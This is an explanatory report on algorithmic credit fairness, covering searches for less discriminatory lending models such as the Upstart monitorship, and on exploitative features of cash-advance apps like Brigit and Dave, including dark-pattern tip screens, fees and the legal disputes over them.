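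A lender might also argue that a fairer model with the same performance cannot exist, because the groups repay at different rates. If everyone in the two groups of 100 applicants from the beginning borrowed $10,000 on the terms above, 92 people in group A and 86 in group B would be expected to repay. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly those people and earn $178,000. To approve equal numbers from each group, it would have to turn away six applicants in group A who would have repaid, reducing its profit by 3.4%, to $172,000.

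The calibrated model in that example approves 80 people in group A and 40 in group B and earns only $78,000, which leaves plenty of room, mathematically, for a rule that approves equal numbers and earns more. Laufer and colleagues prove more generally that the conflict between equal approvals and performance is unavoidable only for models that are already extremely accurate, far more accurate than those they tested.

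This shows that a fairer alternative could exist, but not how the lender could find one. If the lender had only the two scores in the example, it could equalise approvals at 80 by approving 40 more people at 20% risk. It would lose an average of $400 on each, cutting its profit by a fifth, to $62,000. The researchers acknowledge that a rule can exist in theory without anyone being able to build it.

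They also show that even a lender that knew everything about its applicants could not, in general, efficiently determine whether a fairer model of equal performance exists. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. But such a lender could efficiently get as close to the fairest model as it liked. If the law asks only for noticeably fairer alternatives, the difficulty of finding the fairest one is a poor excuse for not looking.

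### Trade-offs in credit and mortgage data

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun looked for fairer models using data that record whether borrowers repaid. Their method measures the share of good borrowers the original model refuses and the share of defaulters it approves. Among all linear models, which add up weighted inputs, it then searches those that do no worse on either rate for the one with the smallest gap between groups. If no model qualifies, the method can prove it. Preventing either rate from rising protects the lender better than keeping accuracy fixed, because a model could make the same number of mistakes but lose money by approving more defaulters and refusing fewer good borrowers.

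Each of 18 audits, covering three data sets, two kinds of original model and three market conditions, found a fairer model. The improvement held up on fresh data in 15 of the 18.

The most useful result comes from 10,459 credit files published by FICO, the credit-scoring company. The original model, a logistic regression, refused good borrowers with thin credit files 13.9 percentage points more often than other good borrowers. The alternative cut this gap to 3.3 points. It also refused slightly fewer good borrowers overall (50.9% instead of 52.3%) and approved slightly fewer defaulters (8.6% instead of 9.6%). On these data, a lender using the original model was giving up both fairness and money. Lenders sometimes use the thickness of a credit file as a stand-in for race in internal audits, but a model that closes the gap between thin and thick files may leave much of the racial gap.

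I would be wary of the results on German borrowers.

The audit sample there contained only about 200 people, with 56 inputs for each. The original model refused 36% of the good borrowers, while the alternative refused none and approved slightly fewer defaulters. An improvement that large probably means the search fitted those 200 people too closely, the danger Laufer and colleagues describe.

Public mortgage data are much more plentiful, but they can't show how well a model predicts default. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, suggest comparing different kinds of model before fine-tuning any of them, because this takes less skill and computing. They apply the idea to five standard kinds of model, using the mortgage records that US lenders published for 2021. These records contain no defaults or credit scores, so "accuracy" can only mean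 agreement with lenders' past decisions. A model that corrects an unfair pattern in those decisions therefore looks less accurate.

Samad and colleagues also cite their own earlier work on mortgage models, which used a training method called distribution matching. They report that it reduced racial disparities in approvals by 13% and borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20%, with no loss of accuracy. The National Fair Housing Alliance, an advocacy group where most of them work, published the results in 2024 with FairPlay, a company that sells this kind of model tuning. The results are encouraging, but both organizations had an interest in favorable findings.

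### Upstart and its monitor

The Upstart monitorship is more informative because the monitor could test fairer models on a working lender's own data and estimate the effect on profit. The dispute that led to it began in February 2020, when the Student Borrower Protection Center alleged that Upstart charged graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges more than similar borrowers from elsewhere. Upstart rejected the finding, but before the monitoring started, it stopped grouping colleges by their students' admission test scores and grouped them by graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted the figures so that colleges attended mainly by one minority group counted, on average, the same as others.

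Relman Colfax, the law firm that led the monitoring, then searched for a fairer version of the model by trying many combinations of inputs and settings. Upstart's model predicts both default and early repayment, since investors lose interest income when a borrower repays early. Upstart combines the model's errors into a single score, whose formula is confidential. The table shows the two alternatives Relman Colfax examined most closely in its 2022 report.

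| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Adverse impact ratio (AIR) | Higher for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group tested |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Their yearly return | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |

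Relman Colfax estimated that the original model's error score had a standard error of 10 points, and it accepted any fairer model that was no more than 10 points worse. Model 2 met this limit, but Model 4 did not. The firm could also have defended a limit of 20 points, based on a 95% range, which would have let Model 4 through. A calculation based on Upstart's own, larger number of test runs would have given a limit of about 5 points, which Model 2 would barely have met. The choice of limit determined whether Black applicants' AIR would reach 0.90, and statistics alone could not show which limit was right.

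The cost also rose faster than the benefit. Model 4 would have added almost three times as many loans as Model 2 but cost investors more than three times as much profit. This fits the break-even arithmetic, because a lender that approves more applicants moves further from the cut-off, although the alternatives also changed the prices of loans that Upstart would have approved anyway. In *Algorithmic UDAP*, Gillis and colleagues ask whether lenders should trade accuracy for fairness at a fixed rate, such as two points of disparity for each point of accuracy. The Upstart figures suggest that a fixed rate would not account enough for the higher cost per added loan of larger changes.

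Upstart would have gained from either model because it earns a fee on each loan an applicant accepts, while its partner banks and investors bear the losses when loans do badly. An investor expecting 8% a year would have had to accept about 7.5% under Model 2, so Upstart had some reason to fear that investors would withdraw.

But the profit figures may well be too pessimistic. Relman Colfax calculated them as if Upstart's original model always predicted risk correctly, so any different prediction counted as an error. Yet the original model overestimated defaults on past loans, and Model 4 overestimated them the least of the three models. The firm also could not count the money Upstart might have made from good borrowers whom its model had rejected. Model 2 predicted default as well as the original did, so much of its extra error probably came from predicting early repayment, which costs investors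 some interest but does not harm borrowers.

The firm also checked whether a small lead lasts. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on older loans, then tested both on loans from early 2019. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on the later loans, where it beat the simplified Upstart model in two of five subsets. This is good evidence that part of a model's lead can vanish within months, though it is weakened by the firm's use of data up to 2021 to decide which inputs the alternative should drop, which may have helped the alternative on the later loans.

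According to the same report, Upstart normally replaces its model only if the new one improves the error score by at least 1 point, which it considers enough to justify the cost of an update. Upstart can therefore plausibly say that losing 4.8 points matters. This makes it fairly consistent by Relman Colfax's own test, which is whether a lender ignores equal losses elsewhere.

Nobody used Model 2 on real applicants because Upstart replaced its model before Relman Colfax had finished. The dispute was unresolved when the firm published its final report in March 2024. Upstart maintained that its stricter rule could still reduce disparities substantially, but the firm had not verified this. Upstart also proposed a special purpose credit programme that would offer lower rates to disadvantaged groups, identified partly by neighbourhood. The firm and the two advocacy groups declined to help design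 it and did not say whether they thought it was a good idea.

### Engineering cost and legal risk

Computing is the cheapest part of a search, at least for small models. Hays and colleagues estimate that their four million models would cost about $165 to train on rented computers, or $0.00004 each. A lender's models are far larger, but the main expense is likely to be paying people to check a new model, explain it to partners and put it into use. None of these studies measures that expense. Upstart's 1-point rule gives a rough idea of it, implying that an update costs the company about as much as 1 point of error.

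Engineering cost can also determine which groups benefit from the better methods. Upstart now uses adversarial debiasing, in which a second model predicts applicants' race from the first model's scores. But it told its monitor, Relman Colfax, that because of operating costs it would use the technique to reduce disparate impact only when a group's AIR fell below 0.80. Between 0.80 and 0.90, it would generally use an older method. Relman Colfax recommended adversarial debiasing in both cases.

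Upstart's *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing*, an undated company article, weakens the argument that fairer models sacrifice too much accuracy or profit. It describes a version of the method that trains the main model for accuracy alone, then uses a separate model to adjust its predictions. Upstart says this version runs faster, is easier to extend to new products, and makes lending significantly fairer with minimal loss of accuracy, but the article contains no figures. If the method is as easy to use and loses as little accuracy as Upstart suggests, the company has little reason to reserve it for the largest gaps.

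Researchers have measured legal risk less than any other cost. Relman Colfax thought a court would probably accept Model 2 as a viable alternative, but conceded that a court could instead require equal measured performance. It did not estimate the value of avoiding penalties or bad publicity, which a fairer model might do. The 2026 change to Regulation B has since removed most of the federal legal risk for personal loans like Upstart's, so the remaining risk comes mainly from states that recognise disparate impact. A lender that weighs only profit against penalties would therefore find a 3.6% loss harder to justify now than in 2022.

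## How do exploitative loan features get built, and how are they defended?

A loan feature can exploit borrowers without discriminating between groups, so tests such as the adverse impact ratio may miss it. To find exploitation, a team has to ask how much the feature would earn if borrowers understood it and could easily refuse it.

US consumer law includes a similar test. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, can act against a practice that causes substantial injury if consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury and the benefits do not outweigh it. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) applies this test to Brigit, an app that advances people small sums until payday. The agency did not need to show that Brigit treated any group worse than another.

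The FTC alleged that FloatMe, a similar app, both misled customers about its advances and discriminated against people who receive public assistance. The agency also alleged that the company had no basis for claiming that an algorithm would raise customers' limits.

The table lists four cases against cash-advance apps. No court has made final findings on the allegations in any of them.

| App | Main allegations | Outcome |
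|---|---|---|
| Brigit | Advances far smaller than advertised; obstacles to cancelling | $18 million settlement, 2023 |
| FloatMe | The same, plus false claims about an algorithm and discrimination | $3 million settlement, 2024 |
| Cleo AI | Advances smaller and slower than advertised; obstacles to cancelling | $17 million settlement, 2025 |
| Dave | Advances far smaller than advertised; undisclosed fees and misleading "tips" | Still in court in November 2026 |

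### The price of a $100 advance

Suppose someone borrows $100 for ten days and pays $8: a $5 express fee to get the money at once and a $3 tip. The annual percentage rate (APR) scales that cost up to a year:

(8 ÷ 100) × (365 ÷ 10) = 2.92, or 292%.

Lenders object that nobody keeps a ten-day advance for a year, and that the $8 fee is less than many banks charge for an overdraft. That is fair for a single advance, but someone who takes a new $100 advance every ten days pays about $292 in fees over a year while never borrowing more than $100 at a time.

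A person can easily become that borrower. Suppose someone earns $1,000 each payday, spends all of it and then gets an unexpected $100 bill. The app advances the $100 and takes $108 from the next pay. This leaves $892 to cover $1,000 of expenses, so the borrower is short again without any new emergency. *Nickel and Dimed*, a brief from the Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group, describes how repeated fees create "demand for the next loan". The apps usually debit the borrower's bank account directly, so the lender may be repaid before the borrower can pay rent.

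### Fees that borrowers notice late

Cash-advance apps often advertise no interest and charge in other ways. Brigit offered advances only to people who paid $9.99 a month for membership. According to the FTC, only about 1% of members ever had access to the advertised $250, and about 20% could get no advance at all. Members who got an advance could not cancel until they repaid it. For someone who owed $100, the monthly fee equaled a finance charge of more than 121%.

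The National Law Review summarises allegations that Cleo AI told customers how much they could borrow only after they had subscribed and the company had set a payment date. By then a customer in a hurry has little reason to start again with another lender.

The Justice Department's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2024) describes how Dave used a default to collect tips. A screen told users their advance was on its way, above a large green button labelled "Thank you!" that typically added a 15% tip when tapped. To leave no tip, a user had to find a smaller white button on a white background, then drag a slider all the way to the left while food disappeared from around a cartoon child. The screen promised "healthy meals", but Dave gave 10 cents to charity for each percentage point of the tip. On a $100 advance, a 15% tip was $15, of which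 Dave kept $13.50.

### Charging for urgency

A lender can also charge more to people who are unlikely to refuse. Suppose two applicants want $5,000 for a year and have the same risk of default, but one would refuse any rate above 15% and the other would accept 25%. A lender that can predict this earns up to $500 more from the second applicant. People in distress are less likely to refuse, so a model that maximises revenue may charge them more even if nobody on the team intended it.

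There is some evidence that this happens. Chu and colleagues found in 2023 that women paid higher rates on a Chinese peer-to-peer lending platform after it began setting rates with machine learning. The women were less sensitive to price but no riskier as borrowers. In the US, the rulings against "market forces" mentioned earlier, such as one from a 2008 case against Countrywide Bank cited by Coots and colleagues, could protect women from this. They would not help if the lender overcharged desperate people in every group equally.

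Lenders can also use an express fee to charge more to people who need money urgently, without a model to identify them. Dave charged between $3 and $25 for immediate payment. Users who didn't pay the fee waited two to three business days, so people whose rent was due that day had to pay it.

### Using a borrower's contacts

In India, Kenya and other countries where many people have no credit history, loan apps often ask for access to data on the borrower's phone. The data can help a model score someone a bank would reject. But debt collectors can also use the phone's contact list to shame people who pay late, and some have called or messaged borrowers' relatives, friends and employers.

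In 2022 the Reserve Bank of India told lenders that their apps must not access contact lists, call logs or media files. Kenya's narrower rules, from the same year, forbid digital lenders from using a customer's contacts to send messages about a late payment. India's approach is easier to enforce because an inspector can see which permissions an app requests, while a Kenyan official needs evidence of what collectors did with the data. In September 2023, Kenya's data protection commissioner fined Mulla Pride, which ran two loan apps, almost 3 million shillings (about $20,000). People had received threatening calls and messages after the company obtained their details from others.

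A product team should decide whether to collect borrowers' contacts when it chooses the app's permissions. If the underwriting team collects them to improve credit scoring, the debt collection team can find another use for them later.

### Do tips and express fees count as interest?

The APR of the $100 advance is 292% if both charges count, about 183% if only the express fee counts and zero if neither does. The Military Lending Act caps the yearly cost of most loans to US service members at 36%, which allows a charge of about 99 cents on $100 for ten days. An app that has to count these charges could hardly offer the advance to service members.

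Lenders argue that the fee for faster payment and the tip are both optional. A borrower who waits a few days and declines to tip pays neither, so in their view the credit itself is free. The CFPB has accepted much of this argument. NCLC's *Earned Wage Payday Loans Are Loans Despite CFPB’s Claim*, which opposes the Bureau's advisory opinion, reports the Bureau's position that certain advances on earned wages are not loans and that their costs are not finance charges.

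Courts have so far rejected the argument that these advances are not loans. NCLC's *Courts Reject Claims that Payday Loan Apps Don’t Offer Loans* (2026) lists 16 rulings, nine of them from 2026. In all 16, the court treated the advances as credit or found that the plaintiff had plausibly alleged that they were. Several judges took the same view of tips and express fees. But in most of these rulings, the court only refused to dismiss the case or to send it to arbitration, so the app companies could still win some of the cases. In *Russell v. Dave* (December 2025), a federal court in California went further and found that Dave's express fees and tips are finance charges under the Military Lending Act.

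The lenders' argument works better for tips than for express fees, provided people know they are tipping. Dave and Brigit advertised instant money for emergencies. Someone who needs $100 today has little use for it a few days later, so for that person the express fee is the price of the loan.

### Reasons in company documents

The filings against Brigit and Dave quote emails, chats and test results that companies seldom publish. Government lawyers picked the passages that helped their case, and some might look less damaging in context. The quoted material is still the most direct evidence of why teams built these features.

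Brigit wanted to keep its subscribers. The FTC alleges that the company stopped people from cancelling inside the app to "increase friction to delete", added a compulsory survey so that fewer customers would leave, and turned the text that customers had to click light grey. The grey text was meant to help "stop leakage" after Brigit had cut some users' advances to $50. At one point, customers who wanted to leave had to decline an offer to pause their subscription twice, answer the survey and refuse a free month. A company email cited a "pretty clear business argument" for making cancellation "so frictionful".

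None of these changes made the product better for customers, and the quoted passages give no legal or technical reason for them. Brigit told Kiplinger that it "vehemently denies" the allegations (*Users of Fintech App Brigit to Get $18M in Refunds*). The FTC (2024) sent 1,818,930 refunds totalling more than $17 million, an average of less than one month's membership fee each.

Dave tested its tip screen much as a careful team would test any feature. According to the Justice Department, when the company hid the meals from some users, the share of new users who paid a tip fell by about a third and tip revenue fell by almost a quarter. The staff who analysed the results recommended showing the meals to everyone again, and Jason Wilk, the chief executive, concluded that the meals were important for preserving revenue. One executive had described the screen to Wilk as a "dark / guilt inducing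 design pattern" that helped bring in money.

The experiment comes close to measuring exploitation directly, because it shows how much tip revenue depended on a misleading picture. Some of the lost tips may have come from people who wanted to feed children, but they too had misunderstood where most of the money went. The company judged the result by revenue. If it had also counted the users who didn't know they had tipped, the test could have supported removing the screen.

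Dave called the lawsuit "government overreach" and said it contains many inaccuracies, Banking Dive reported. The Justice Department's *United States Files Complaint Against Dave Inc. and CEO Jason Wilk* states that officials would have to prove their allegations at trial.

### How app makers think about fairness

Between August 2023 and February 2024, a researcher interviewed 25 people connected with companies that use AI to lend through phone apps in low- and middle-income countries, out of more than 160 invited. Nearly half of the interviewees were managers outside the data science team, and the rest were data scientists, investors and research partners. Most were based in the United States, far from the borrowers. The interviews lasted about an hour, and the analysis focused on gender. The study reports these people's beliefs and can't show how their apps treat borrowers, because the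 researcher did not examine any company's loans or models.

All the companies except one insisted they were fair, but only one interviewee described a specific way of measuring fairness. Some argued that a model that never receives a borrower's gender cannot be biased. Others thought their app was fair because anyone with a phone could apply, or because it reached people banks ignore. "Every loan you sell is a fair loan," said a senior manager whose company lends to labourers and electricians.

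Under this idea of fairness, no loan could count as exploitative. A $100 advance would be fair at any price, and a second advance to cover the shortage left by the first would count as doing more good.

The one interviewee who measured fairness compared her company's earnings from each group with that group's risk, and thought it unfair to earn more than the risk justified. This check would detect a lender that charges women more because they are less sensitive to price, but not one that overcharges everybody. Her company was the only one with an ethics committee.

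Commercial pressure worked in the other direction. Several employees said investors had pushed them towards customers who were easier to reach. Several interviewees said their models are designed to maximise lifetime value, the revenue a customer brings in over time minus the cost of winning and serving them. A borrower who borrows again every ten days can score highly on that measure.

One chief executive complained about "social justice warriors" who want lenders to correct economic inequality, and argued that lending to people who cannot repay harms them. He is right about the harm, but his argument is about whom a lender should refuse and doesn't address what it should charge the people it accepts.

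### Four defences

Companies most often defend these products by saying they serve people whom banks turn away. Dave told Payments Dive that it serves "millions of Americans poorly served by the legacy financial system". The Center for Responsible Lending replies in *New Policy Brief Payday Loan Apps Draining Workers’ Pay* that such lenders have "co-opted the language of financial inclusion".

The Justice Department's figures suggest that Dave provided less access to money than it advertised. It offered first-time customers no money more than three quarters of the time, and when it did make an offer, the most common amount was $25. A responsible lender has to refuse many people, but it can do so without first promising them $500.

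Access to expensive credit can still help borrowers. Björkegren and colleagues reported in 2022 on a randomised trial in Nigeria, in which a digital lender approved some applicants regardless of their credit scores. About three months later, these applicants reported noticeably higher well-being. The researchers found no significant effect on other measures of welfare and could rule out large increases or decreases in income or spending. The follow-up was short, and the trial covered one product in one country. The result is a reasonable argument for offering small loans but does not justify a hidden fee, because a lender can offer the same loan with the price on the first screen.

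The second defence is that adults choose these loans. A 2022 study by Allcott and colleagues tested part of this defence in an experiment with a large US payday lender. The least experienced quarter of borrowers underestimated how likely they were to borrow again, but the rest predicted it correctly on average. Borrowers would also pay a good deal for an incentive to avoid future borrowing, which suggests they did not fully trust themselves to stop. In the study's model, banning payday loans made borrowers worse off, while limits on repeat borrowing might make them better off.

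These results support the choice defence for a loan with a clear price. They give it little support for Dave's tips, because an analysis by the company's own staff found that customers were "still unaware they left a tip", so they were not knowingly choosing to pay one. The findings on repeat borrowing also give some support to a proposal in the Center for Responsible Lending's *Nickel and Dimed* (2025) to cap fees and tips per month as well as per loan, and to stop several lenders from advancing money against the same wages.

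Legality is the third defence, and it depends heavily on place and time. Baltimore has sued the app Dave over excessive interest, and Dave replies that the city exceeded its powers by using a local ordinance, according to Law360's *Payday Lender Says Baltimore Oversteps Its Power With Suit*. Law360's *Colo. AG Accuses EarnIn Of Making Illegal Payday Loans* reports that Colorado's attorney general accuses another app, EarnIn, of making illegal payday loans at 1,000% a year or more.

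Dave has applied to set up a national bank, which could charge more than state caps allow, according to *Payday Loan App Dave Files National Bank Application* (Rouzer, 2026). Two other high-cost lenders, Enova and OppFi, recently withdrew applications to buy national banks. If regulators approve Dave's application, the same advance could become lawful in a state that now forbids it, with no change in what the borrower pays, so a team that defends the feature as legal has shown only that it is allowed to build it.

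The last defence is competition, since a company that gives up a profitable feature may lose out to rivals that keep it. Brigit told its staff that it "had to make changes" because it expected many customers to leave after the pandemic. Competition also lowers prices, but mainly those that customers can compare. Brigit's advertisements mocked "the other guys" for charging $5.99 for an instant transfer. In June 2022 Brigit introduced a 99-cent fee, and the FTC alleges that it kept promising free transfers.

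Dave's later results make it harder to argue that a company needs such features to survive. The company replaced tips and express fees with a single charge, starting with customers who joined from 4 December 2024. Rouzer gives the charge as $5 or 5% of the advance, whichever is higher. PYMNTS's *Dave’s Next Chapter Tests the Economics of AI Consumer Credit* (2026) reports that revenue grew by 31% in the third quarter of 2026. The company clearly survived the change, though the growth does not prove that the change paid for itself, because many things affect revenue.

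Removing the deceptive feature made the price clearer for borrowers, but not always lower. Under the old system, someone who waited for the advance and didn't tip paid only the $1 monthly membership. Now even a $25 advance costs $5, which is an APR of 730% if it is repaid in ten days.

### When employees object

Unlike the students in the lending experiment, employees have something to lose when they reject a profitable feature. Widder and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21 about ethical concerns ranging from privacy to military work. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns because of personal insecurity and their organisations' incentives. They had already noticed a problem, so teaching engineers to recognise unethical features would not have been enough.

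The company records fit this account. Brigit's employees complained that the cancellation process was "making a lot of people angry in the name of retention" and did not match the company's values. Brigit kept the process until it faced outside pressure. In January 2022 it let customers cancel inside the app again, to avoid losing its place in Apple's app store. In July, after learning of the FTC's investigation, it dropped the free-month screen.

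Staff at Dave repeatedly proposed a way for customers to opt out of tipping. One document put a "no tip" button at the top of a list of future projects, and a presentation recommended telling customers much earlier what the money would cost. The Justice Department alleges that the company adopted neither suggestion. A button takes little work to build, so effort is unlikely to have been the obstacle. Dave began moving customers off tips a month after the FTC sued it, although the company attributes the change to positive customer feedback.

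These cases probably make objections look less effective than they are. When a manager listens and drops a bad feature, there is no lawsuit and nobody outside the company hears about it. The examples also come from two firms whose products depended on the disputed charges. A team elsewhere might win the same argument easily if the feature earned little.

Written objections can matter even when managers ignore them. Dave employees called the tip screen a "dark pattern" in a chat, and although this did not get the screen changed, the government now quotes their messages as evidence that the company knew. The Justice Department has also sued Wilk personally, which gives other executives a reason to take such warnings seriously but also gives cautious companies a reason to discourage staff from writing them down.
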